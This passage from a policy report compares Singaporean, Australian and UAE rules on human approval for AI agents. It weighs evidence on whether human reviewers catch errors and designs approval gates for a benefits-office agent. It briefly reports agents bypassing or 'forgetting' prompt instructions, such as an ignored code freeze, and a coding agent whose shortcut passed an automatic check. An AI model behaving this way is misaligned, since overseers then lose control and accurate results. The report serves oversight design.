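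The third kind of checkpoint depends on what the agent does, so it covers only part of distributional novelty. An agent that follows its usual steps on a very unusual claim would not trigger it. IMDA also advises denying an action by default if no approval policy covers it or if the human supervisors can't be reached. This default is safe for deleting a database, but holding a payment that a family needs for rent does harm, much as Waymo's cars did when they waited for answers in the middle of junctions.

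Reversibility also comes up earlier, when an organisation assesses whether a task suits an agent. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a contract or a sale does.

### What the May edition added

A copy of what appears to be the original January edition, hosted by compliancehub.wiki (2026), already recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions". Version 1.5 came out on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had sent feedback, and its list of main changes doesn't include the checkpoint categories. The June update added a case study from the drug company MSD.

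The May edition added system complexity and reliance on other companies' agents to the factors that raise risk. It also advised organisations to track how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take. Its most useful addition for building a gate is IMDA's preference for fixed rules in the system over instructions in the agent's prompt, especially for riskier actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. Jason Lemkin's code freeze had this weakness because it existed only as text.

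In the new case studies, companies apply the same advice very differently. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as corrections to accounting categories, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

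Dayos treats every request in the first group as fully reversible, but whether a request can be reversed depends on who makes it. If an impostor obtains a password reset, the company can lock the account again but can't undo what the impostor has read.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run terminal commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a terminal command can be permanent, even though a command can do more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. For example, a developer who has approved fetching a web page may get a new request if a later command also writes a file.

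At the data company Terminal 3, the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer before each monthly run by the payroll agent. The limit equals base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. If salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the limit is $525,000. This limit alone would still let the agent overpay one employee by $20,000, so the company also limits expense claims and fixes the contribution rates.

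### What Australia requires under AGT.1.2

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital technology, published its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum describes itself as best practice guidance but separates what government agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. It covers agents that agencies use themselves, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal two weeks later.

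Criterion AGT.1.2, on human oversight, comes under the heading "Agencies must". DTA requires agencies to keep either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and to define clearly how agents and people coordinate. It then says they "should" monitor the whole system, including tools that belong to others. Six practices follow:

1. Build in oversight through one of the two models.
2. Define how to monitor agents in real time.
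3. Have people review results at key stages.
4. Enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.
5. Document how cases escalate and who is accountable.
6. Make interactions and escalations accessible.

It is unclear whether the fourth item is mandatory. Its list has no introductory phrase, whereas the criteria before and after it introduce their lists with "This may include", which makes those items optional. However, the heading "Agencies must" suggests that the fourth item is mandatory.

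Even if the item is mandatory, an agency could comply by giving a supervisor a stop button, without requiring approval before the agent acts. The agent could then permanently delete a record before the supervisor had time to press the button.

On the addendum's background page, DTA comes closer to setting a threshold by giving payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples of sensitive actions that a person approves in advance. However, these examples illustrate one mode of oversight and aren't part of the criterion. The same page describes a "human-out-of-the-loop" mode, in which people only audit the system periodically and check samples of its actions afterwards. An agency that relied on this mode alone would not meet AGT.1.2, which offers only the other two modes.

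### Rollback and kill switches in the addendum

The addendum's criteria on governance, design, testing, integration, monitoring and decommissioning do not define "irreversible". The background page describes agents' tasks as ones that "can be rolled back", but a letter cannot be rolled back once a claimant has read it.

Under criterion AGT.3.4, another "must", DTA requires agencies to design fail-safes such as automatic rollbacks, and to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. DTA doesn't say what those minimums should be, so an agency would have to decide how quickly the switch works, who may use it and whether it also cancels queued actions.

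The requirements for approvals are weaker than those for kill switches. Under AGT.3.5 and AGT.3.6, agencies "should" maintain approvals for high-impact tools and build the agent's decision logic so that it can't bypass them. For irreversible actions, approvals need the stronger requirement, because a kill switch can prevent further wrongful payments but only an approval gate can prevent the first.

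The provisions on stopping are also hard to find. DTA's introductory summary of the addendum lists kill switches and rollback under decommissioning, but the decommissioning criterion covers only shutting agents down securely and removing or reusing their data, tools and logs. The provisions on emergency stops are under design.

In one of the addendum's firmest rules, DTA says agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data is fit for the agent's level of autonomy. Like Canada's scoring, this is a check on the whole project and doesn't stop any particular action.

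### What the UAE has deployed

In April 2026, the UAE announced that it wants AI agents to take over half of its government's sectors, services and operations within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs aims to convert a larger share, 75% of its operations and services, and the Presidential Court 75% of its services.

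The first agents are more modest than these targets. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four launched in May: one helps staff buy goods and services, one helps verify data for tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff, and one manages IT services and helps technical teams solve problems. In September the government presented a system of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Most of these systems seem to advise or assist staff, so they give little evidence of how an agent would decide a citizen's case.

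That may change in March 2027, when the government plans to introduce Mira, an assistant through which people will use federal services. The state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) says the Cabinet approved the rollout in November, along with a strategy for agents and a shared platform for running them. One of the strategy's targets is to cut the time government operations take by at least half. Mira will focus at first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

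### Which decisions UAE officials keep

The UAE appears to have published no list of decisions reserved for officials, and no amount or risk score above which an agent must ask a human. The best evidence of the government's policy is what Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said on a conference panel in October. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he ruled out letting agents make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, and named passport renewal as a suitable task.

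Al Olama also said that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. He said the government wasn't considering AI for the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* doesn't list which services are in each group. To meet its 50% target through services alone, the government would need agents to take on about five of every seven services in the 70% group.

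Taken literally, the livelihood rule is stricter than anything in the Singaporean or Australian guidance, because it bars the agent from deciding at all. It is also hard to apply. A foreign worker who is refused a work permit can lose their income, and even a failed passport renewal could make someone lose a job abroad. Yet work permits are among the first services planned for Mira. The rule would allow Mira to collect the documents and submit a permit application, but not to refuse one. The government hasn't made clear whether Mira will only handle the paperwork or also refuse applications.

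A guide to designing services with agents, launched in August, adds a different kind of approval. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), the agent should explain the steps to the customer and get their approval before it acts. It should hand exceptional cases to an employee, and customers can object or ask for corrections. The approval step protects people from applications they didn't want to make, but it doesn't help much with refusals, because letting the agent submit an application doesn't mean agreeing to let it reject the application.

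The government also requires every federal agent to connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and "thoughts" so that AI systems and people can audit them continuously. Logging an action doesn't make it wait for approval. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so the logged thoughts are weaker evidence than the logged actions.

Al Olama compared the permissions planned for agents to the "maker and checker" systems in banks, in which one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. If an official were the checker, such a system would be an approval gate. But an engineer would need to know which transactions require a checker in order to build it.

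### The three approaches against the five criteria

In the table, "named" means the text or statement explicitly ties the criterion to human involvement. "Implied" means a related risk, example or safeguard covers part of the criterion.

| Criterion | Singapore | Australia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Named, with examples | Named in AGT.1.2, without a definition | Absent |
| Consequence transfer | Implied by high-stakes actions and the risk of disrupting other systems | Implied by high-risk actions and mass notifications | Implied by the livelihood rule |
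| Distributional novelty | Implied by atypical behaviour and the denial of new actions | Implied by tests with unexpected inputs and monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Implied by handing exceptional cases to an employee |
| Value conflict | Implied by the risk of agents with conflicting goals | Implied by monitoring for conflicts between agents | Absent |
| Legal significance | Implied by final decisions in legal fields and actions that may create liability | Implied by advance approval for entitlements | Implied by the livelihood rule |

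Irreversibility is the only criterion that any of the three countries names, and the UAE's public statements don't mention it. The UAE column relies on announcements and press reports, so the country's internal rules may be more detailed.

Several of the implied entries are weak. For Australia, the closest text to novelty is partly a duty to test agents (DTA, AGT.6.1). Testing an agent on strange inputs before launch shows how it handles them, but doesn't ensure that a strange claim received after launch goes to a person.

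The value conflict entries have a similar problem. IMDA's example is a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks them to protect revenue. Both aims are legitimate, but IMDA lists the clash only as a risk and not among the checkpoints. Australia's DTA suggests monitoring for conflicts between agents and having a way to resolve them. Neither approach covers the housing case from the first section, where a single agent has to choose between two families.

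None of the three clearly covers legal significance as Article 22 does. IMDA's reference to liability may concern lawsuits against the organisation, but a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may never sue. Australia's reference to entitlements is closer to Article 22, but it appears only as an example on the background page.

### Whether an engineer could build a gate

To build an approval gate, an engineer needs an event that software can recognise, any limit that applies, a person to ask and a default if nobody answers. Singapore's framework supplies much of this. Software can hold payments, deletions and outgoing messages for approval. The delivery example includes a formula, so if the median route is 12 km, the agent has to ask before choosing one of 24 km. If nobody answers, IMDA's default is to deny the action. The organisation still has to choose the reviewer and set limits that keep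 the number of requests manageable.

An engineer couldn't tell from AGT.1.2 alone which commands to hold for approval, because "irreversible" and "high-risk" describe effects rather than commands. The background page helps with payments and entitlements, but "mass notifications" needs a threshold, which one agency might set at 100 recipients and another at 100,000. Both could claim to follow the addendum, as could an agency with no approval gate.

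The UAE's livelihood rule would need the most interpretation. Software can recognise a command that refuses a work permit, but not every action that might eventually lead to someone losing a job. For example, a tax agent that flags a small shop for an audit could start a process that ends with the shop closing. The government would have to turn the rule into a list of acts, such as refusing a permit or suspending a trade licence. It could then enforce the list through the control tower, which every federal agent must connect to, if it gave the tower the power to hold actions as well as log them.

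### Who should set the thresholds

All three governments leave much of the detail to the organisation that runs the agent. DTA (2026) defends this on the grounds that different uses need different levels of control. The same command can have different effects in two agencies. If a weather service has to wait for approval before it sends a storm warning to a million people, some of them could die because of the delay, but a tax office can easily wait an hour before it sends a million payment demands. Agencies also know things that a central rule-writer doesn't, such as whether a backup exists and when it expires. They can also update their thresholds as the technology changes, without waiting for a new national standard.

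The strongest argument against letting agencies set their own thresholds for human approval is that they may have reasons to set them too high. UAE ministers know that the government will judge them on the speed of adoption, and each approval gate slows adoption. Any agency that wants to save staff time has a similar incentive. Separate thresholds also mean that whether a claimant gets a human decision depends on which office handles the case, and claimants can't easily find out what the rule is. Small agencies may lack the expertise to set thresholds.

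The government could address most of these problems by listing acts that always need a person's approval, such as refusing or stopping a benefit, revoking a licence or permanently deleting official records. Agencies would still have discretion to add to the list and set limits that suit their own work, such as a limit on the size of payments. The list would have to name acts, because a shared scoring method can still let software make decisions that nobody can undo, as Canada's does.

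Agencies should also publish their thresholds. Some would have to withhold details that help fraudsters, such as the exact payment below which nobody checks a claim. But telling people that an official decides every refusal doesn't make fraud easier, and a claimant who is refused could then ask which official made the decision.

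## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Sending a case to an official helps the claimant only if the official can recognise a wrong decision and change it. Experiments suggest that reviewers often can't. When the European Commission's research service gave professionals an AI system's advice on hiring and lending, their decisions were no better than those of professionals without the advice, and worse than if they had always followed it.

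### What a weak reviewer does to the sum

Under the first section's rule, review is worth its cost when p × d × L > c, where d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error. The table changes only d and keeps that section's other invented figures: a 1% chance of error, a $2,000 loss and an $8 review.

| Chance of catching an error | Loss prevented per review | Result after the $8 cost | Smallest loss worth reviewing |
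|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $12 | $4 gain | $1,333 |
| 0.1 | $2 | $6 loss | $8,000 |

If an agent makes 10,000 payments of $2,000 each and 100 are wrong, reviewers who catch 60 of the errors prevent $120,000 in losses and cost $80,000. Reviewers who catch 10 cost the same but prevent only $20,000 in losses. The first group is worth its cost if the agent is wrong more than about 0.67% of the time, and the second if it is wrong more than 4% of the time.

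The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If they wrongly change a share r of the correct ones, and each mistake costs M, review pays only when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × r × M > c

Because 99% of the payments are correct, it matters even if reviewers wrongly hold up only a small share of them (r). Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and each wrongful hold-up costs $50. Review then saves money only if r is below about 8%. If each wrongful hold-up costs $2,000, the limit is about 0.2%.

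### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested reviewers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 experimental currency units (€4.30), which grew to 300 units, and decided how much to repay.

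The researchers used the results to train AI models to give advice on hiring and lending. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, which led them to favour men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third got no AI advice, a third got the fair version and a third got the generic version. The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic affected that grade. The researchers warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

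Even when the AI favored one of the two applicants by the widest possible margin, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whether its advice was fair or discriminatory. This is close to ignoring the advice, since choosing at random would match it about 50% of the time.

| | Lenders: average units repaid | Recruiters: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 109.1 | 59.1 |
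| Generic AI, professionals' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, professionals' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without advice, the professionals did about as well as chance. Getting advice didn't improve their results, although following it would have. The AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had too little data to set aside a test set.

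The advice still affected who got chosen. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. They overrode nearly half of its strongest recommendations, but this did not cancel the bias. Users of the two versions rated them about equally fair, despite the warning.

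In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave possible reasons. They saw their role as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when these conflicted with their own sense of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said that without feedback they couldn't tell whether their decisions, or the AI's advice, had been right.

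### When people follow advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, leads people to reject good advice from a machine. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so the professionals may have preferred their own judgment to anyone's advice.

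Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts in experiments in the Netherlands. In one, participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance, from one of these two sources, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background in a second experiment, which gave the same result on automation bias. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

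*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. They could therefore reject bad advice that seemed wrong to them, but were likely to accept bad advice that confirmed what they already thought. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

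Selective adherence affects how an office should measure d, the share of an agent's errors that a reviewer catches, because an average can hide it. Suppose an agent wrongly recommends refusing 20 claims, ten from each of two groups. An official catches eight of the errors in one group but only two in the other, whose members he tends to distrust. He catches 50% of the errors overall, but only 20% of those affecting the second group.

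### Supervising agents

These experiments all involved single recommendations, but an agent's supervisor may have to follow dozens of steps. The most direct figure comes from the Anthropic coding experiment described earlier, in which human testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, close to the weaker reviewer's rate in the table above.

*The Oversight Fallacy* has no comparable catch rate, but it shows how errors get past people. Data & Society observed a computational biology lab that was testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic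 check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

Checking every step takes time that a reviewer may not have. The report cites a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read them. If staff time costs $48 an hour, the $8 review in the payment example pays for ten minutes. Reading a log of that length would cost $24, twice the loss that even the better reviewer prevents.

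Data & Society sets out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the supervisor can see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its final output.
- **Control:** the supervisor can limit the agent's tools and data, and forbid certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the supervisor can pause, correct or stop the agent in time.

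In the systems studied, builders mostly focused on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a clear account of what the agent has done. But being able to pause an agent is of little use to a supervisor who doesn't know what has gone wrong.

The report also argues that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If so, the value of each review falls faster than the error rate as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1% of payments to 0.1%, and its reviewers, who now rarely see errors, catch 10% of them instead of 60%. If each uncaught error costs $2,000, the average loss prevented per review falls from $12 to 20 cents.

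### Green's argument against oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight can fail and also do harm. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise his argument, such rules generally leave the basic flaws of controversial government algorithms in place, and they also make those algorithms look legitimate and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

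Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that often miscalculates income. When critics object, the agency replies that an official makes every final decision. This reassures the public, so the agency keeps the system. But the official has a few minutes per case and sees only the calculated total, and so misses most errors. When a wrongly refused family complains, the agency can blame the official who signed the refusal.

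Madeleine Elish, who studies automation, called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EDPS (2025) likewise warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Research by Sele and Chugunova (2024), which Chiodo and colleagues cite, suggests that keeping a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce accuracy. This fits Green's concern, since a reviewer can make a system more acceptable without improving it.

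Green proposed requiring agencies to prove first that their oversight works. The agency in the example would have to measure how many miscalculated incomes its officials caught before it could cite them as a safeguard. If they caught 10%, it would have to improve the review, fix the system or give it up.

Data & Society agrees that an individual user shouldn't be the main safety mechanism, but concludes that human oversight is always necessary because it considers failure a normal part of how agents work. It wants to divide oversight between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders would make an agent's actions easier to understand and restrict. Organisations would give reviewers time, training, authority and expertise, and would obtain access to the records needed to investigate incidents.

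Green's test is the better starting point for a public agency that hasn't yet adopted an agent, because claimants can't take their case to another agency if its oversight fails. Data & Society's recommendations become more useful once an agent is in use, or when reviewers catch too few errors. The agency would need to pass Green's test more than once, because officials who catch 60% of errors in a trial with ten cases a day may catch a much smaller share when they have a hundred.

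### What review can offer besides accuracy

Some defenders of human review value it even if it doesn't reduce errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, along with equal treatment and the absence of bias. On this view, a person who loses a benefit should be able to explain her circumstances to someone who can understand them and who must answer for the decision.

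The payment rule leaves this out, but an office could add a value v for each hearing, so that review is worthwhile when p × d × L + v > c. If a hearing cost no more than the $8 review, it would have to be worth more than $6 to justify using the weaker reviewer. That seems a modest value to place on a hearing when someone may lose her home, but a high one for a $10 correction she would never notice.

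The main difficulty with this defence is that an approval step often gives the claimant no hearing, because the official can confirm the agent's recommendation without contacting them. If the official also lacks the power to change the result, accountability becomes the blame-shifting that Green describes. The defence is therefore strongest when the claimant can speak and the reviewer can reverse the decision. Such a review may also catch more errors, because the claimant can supply facts that neither the agent nor the official had.

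In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein accepts that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight, but objects that researchers draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. He distinguishes between overseers who make the final decision, those who operate a system and those who are one input in a supply chain, because their powers and responsibilities differ.

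The objection applies to the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Its recruiters had to predict from six characteristics how many sums a stranger could do, but in their jobs they could have interviewed the applicant or called a former employer. The experiment shows that professionals given the same information as an AI may add nothing to its advice, but not how they would do with better information.

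### What could help reviewers

Neither the Joint Research Centre's experiment nor the Dutch ones tested whether reviewers do better with more time, more authority or independent evidence, so the case for these measures is mostly indirect.

Independent information probably matters most, because an official who reads only the agent's summary can't notice what it leaves out. She needs the original documents and a way to contact the claimant. She should also form her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, though the Dutch results suggest this may not remove her prejudices.

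A reviewer usually learns more from a simple check against the evidence than from an explanation. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw how each characteristic had affected the grade and still chose no better. In the biology lab, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately when it walks. If the lines on the plot didn't alternate, he knew something had gone wrong without reading the agent's log.

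Reviewers who spend more time on each case can usually review fewer cases. Suppose an office has 80 staff hours to review 1,600 payments, 16 of which are wrong. Checking all of them leaves three minutes for each, and if staff catch 10% of errors at that speed, they find one or two. If the office's triggers instead select 400 payments that include 12 of the 16 errors, staff have 12 minutes for each. If they catch 60% of the errors at that speed, they find about seven, even though nobody reviews the other 1,200 payments. This works only if the triggers select well, because any errors they miss, such as the four in this example, go through unreviewed.

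Reviewers' authority to override matters because they may notice an error and still approve it. Staff have a reason to let doubtful cases through if they must meet a daily target, or justify each refusal but no approval. An office can require the same short explanation for either choice and set targets that leave time for overrides. The interviews suggest that it also has to tell staff explicitly that they may go against its usual practice.

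EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Override rates alone are hard to interpret, so the office also needs some cases for which it already knows the right answer.

### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts fictional images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the system reveals that the image was a test and records the result. The tests give screeners regular practice and show the airport how many of the fictional threats they miss.

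An office can do the same by planting errors in an agent's work. At a 1% error rate, 5,000 cases contain only about 50 real errors, and the office may never learn about those its reviewers missed. If it plants 50 errors and staff catch 30, its estimate of d is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. That would justify review in the payment example, where review saves money as long as d is above 40%. If staff caught only five, the interval would be about 4% to 21%, and the office would know that review was losing money. Reviewing the 50 planted cases at $8 each costs $400 in staff time.

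If the office planted only errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The office should also plant cases that look odd but are correct, such as a legitimate payment to a claimant with two surnames. It can then use the share of these that reviewers reject to estimate r for unusual cases, which is probably higher than r for ordinary ones.

The results are more reliable when the planted errors resemble real ones. If the errors are obvious, such as a payment with an extra zero, staff may catch nearly all of them and still miss a plausible mistake like the fruit fly shortcut. An office can make the test more realistic by using errors its agent has made. It also has to block every planted case from taking effect, so that a missed error doesn't lead to a payment or stop someone's benefit.

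Planted cases can reveal selective adherence too. The office can show the same wrongful refusal to different reviewers, changing only the claimant's name. If reviewers catch the error much more often when the name is typically Dutch than when it is typically Moroccan, their overall catch rate overstates how well review protects claimants with typically Moroccan names.

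## Intervention thresholds for an agent in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI agent to read claims, update records, pay small sums and issue overpayment notices, which tell people to repay benefits they weren't entitled to. Reviewers will catch more errors if they see fewer cases, so the office has to choose which actions to send them. The design below combines the five criteria into one set of rules for making that choice. The amounts, volumes and time limits are invented.

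### What the agent may do

The agent takes 10,000 actions a day that change a record, move money or send a notice.

| Action | Number a day | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Read claims, documents and tax data | Not counted | Yes, for claims in its own queue |
| Update a record | 8,000 | Yes, unless a trigger fires |
| Pay up to $500 | 1,800 | Yes, unless a trigger fires |
| Issue an overpayment notice | 200 | No |

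It has no commands for anything else, so it can't delete a claim, make a larger payment or edit the rules that limit it.

The consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes a similar grading for US agencies in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. Systems at the first level only advise, and agents at the second take reversible actions within tight limits. Agents at the third can change important records or make decisions with legal consequences. Before an agent reaches the third level, he wants independent testing, strong isolation and a rehearsed incident plan, but he doesn't ask for a person to approve each consequential decision. The benefits agent would work at all three levels in a single morning, so the office should grade each action separately.

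The office also needs a record of what it has authorised the agent to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, includes a template for this, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile classes each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. Every consequential action gets a checkpoint, an approver and an escalation path, and every limit gets a technical control that enforces it. A profile covers one use of an agent, so the same software would need a second profile to work in a tax office. If the agent hands a task to another agent, the second may do only what both profiles allow. Each organisation using the template chooses its own thresholds.

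### A trigger for each criterion

| Criterion | The action needs approval if | Who sets the trigger | Fixed or computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The system has no confirmed copy of the old record, or the payment goes to a bank account the office has never paid | Managers of the records and payment systems | Computed at run time |
| Consequence transfer | A mistake could leave someone outside the office more than $100 short for over a week | The head of the agency, after consulting claimants' representatives | $100 limit fixed, possible loss computed |
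| Distributional novelty | The claim is further from past claims than 96% of them were, or it depends on a new rule or method | Data team for the distance, lawyers for the list of new rules | Distance computed, list fixed |
| Value conflict | Two of the office's written aims lead to different actions and no rule ranks them | The minister or a public board | Aims fixed, conflict computed |
| Legal significance | The command would refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit | Parliament, with a detailed list from the office's lawyers | Fixed |

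Claimants can read a fixed trigger in advance, and engineers can test it before launch. A computed trigger can account for circumstances that change daily, such as whether last night's backup worked, but it depends on accurate data.

The consequence trigger should cover everyone the action affects. If the agent records that a claimant's partner has moved out, the change may also reduce the partner's benefit. The unit that recovers overpayments shouldn't set the limit for this trigger, because it would have a reason to set it high.

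The agent needs approval to use a new rule or method until staff have checked 450 decisions in a row without finding an error. This is the number calculated earlier for a new law.

A value conflict might arise when a claimant has no money for food and no proof of identity. The office aims to pay urgent claims the same day but also to verify identity before paying, so the agent would stop.

In *Where should governments start with agentic AI*, Ommundsen imagines someone applying for housing benefit at 9 pm on a Sunday and receiving approval by Monday morning, without any government employee logging in. This design would allow that if the agent granted the claim in full and no trigger fired, but a refusal would have to wait for an official.

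### Where to put the gate

The approval gate belongs in the records and payment systems, which can refuse a command whatever the agent has concluded. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish "access control", which limits the data a system can use, from "action control", which limits what it may infer and do at the moment it acts. A payment goes through the gate as follows:

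1. The agent proposes the payment, and the payment system saves it as a draft.
2. The payment system checks the triggers against its own data, including the claimant's payment history and the list of known bank accounts.
3. If no trigger fires, the system makes the payment. Otherwise, it holds the draft and sends it to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer approves, corrects or rejects it. Approval covers only that amount, account and date, so if the agent changes any of them, it has to ask again.

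Safin and Balta call this use of drafts "write staging". They also recommend "tool fencing", in which the tool itself checks each command and rejects any outside its limits.

The gate still relies on some facts that the agent supplies. If the agent misreads a payslip and enters an income of $120 when the claimant earned $1,200, the payment system will accept it as a valid number. The system can reduce this risk by comparing the entry with last month's income and holding any large change. Letters raise a similar problem, because software can't easily distinguish a harmless reminder from a threat to stop someone's benefit. The agent should use fixed templates for letters it sends alone, and a person should approve any other letter.

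The agent also needs its own login. If it borrowed an employee's, the gate would treat its commands as that employee's decisions.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

| Held action | Who decides | What they see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record change that reduces or stops a benefit | Caseworker | Old and new entries, original documents | The old entry stays and the benefit continues |
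| Payment | Payments officer | Amount, bank account, earlier payments | The office pays the last confirmed amount into the last confirmed account |
| Overpayment notice | Debt officer with power to cancel it | Payslips, the calculation, the claimant's explanation | The draft expires after 30 days |
| Value conflict | Official with authority to choose | Both aims and both results | A duty manager chooses the option that is easier to correct |

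In each case, the reviewer reads the documents before seeing the agent's recommendation.

Singapore's default of denying an action when nobody responds works well for the notice but not for a payment that a family needs, so the table's default there is to pay. The office will occasionally lose money this way, but it knows the amount and can usually bear the loss better than the claimant can. Paying by default doesn't work for a new claimant, who has no confirmed amount or account, so those payments should go to the duty manager the same afternoon.

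The World Economic Forum recommends setting time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed, and rotating approvers to counter fatigue and automation bias.

### Whether the reviewers can keep up

The office has 20 reviewers who each work 7 hours a day and spend 8 minutes on a case:

20 × 7 × 60 / 8 = 1,050 reviews a day

Suppose each of the five triggers fires on 4% of actions, or 400 a day. For the legal trigger, these are the 200 overpayment notices and 200 record changes that reduce or stop a benefit. If the triggers are independent, an action avoids all five with a probability of 0.96⁵, or about 81.5%. The number that need review is therefore

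10,000 × (1 − 0.96⁵) ≈ 1,846

The reviewers fall behind by about 796 cases a day. After a five-day week they have a backlog of nearly 4,000, almost four days' work.

This result assumes that the triggers fire independently. The number of reviews could range from 400, if the triggers always fired on the same actions, to 2,000, if they never overlapped. Real triggers would probably overlap, because a new claimant with an unusual household may also have a new bank account. But the office also needs spare capacity, because an event such as a flood can make triggers fire on many claims at once, just as the San Francisco power cut led to many simultaneous requests for help from Waymo's cars.

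Managers may be tempted to shorten the reviews. To clear 1,846 cases, reviewers would have to spend only about four and a half minutes on each, and they would probably catch fewer errors. The office has five better remedies:

| Remedy | What it does to the numbers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise thresholds | The four triggers other than legal effect must fire on about 1.7% of actions instead of 4% | More harmful actions go unreviewed |
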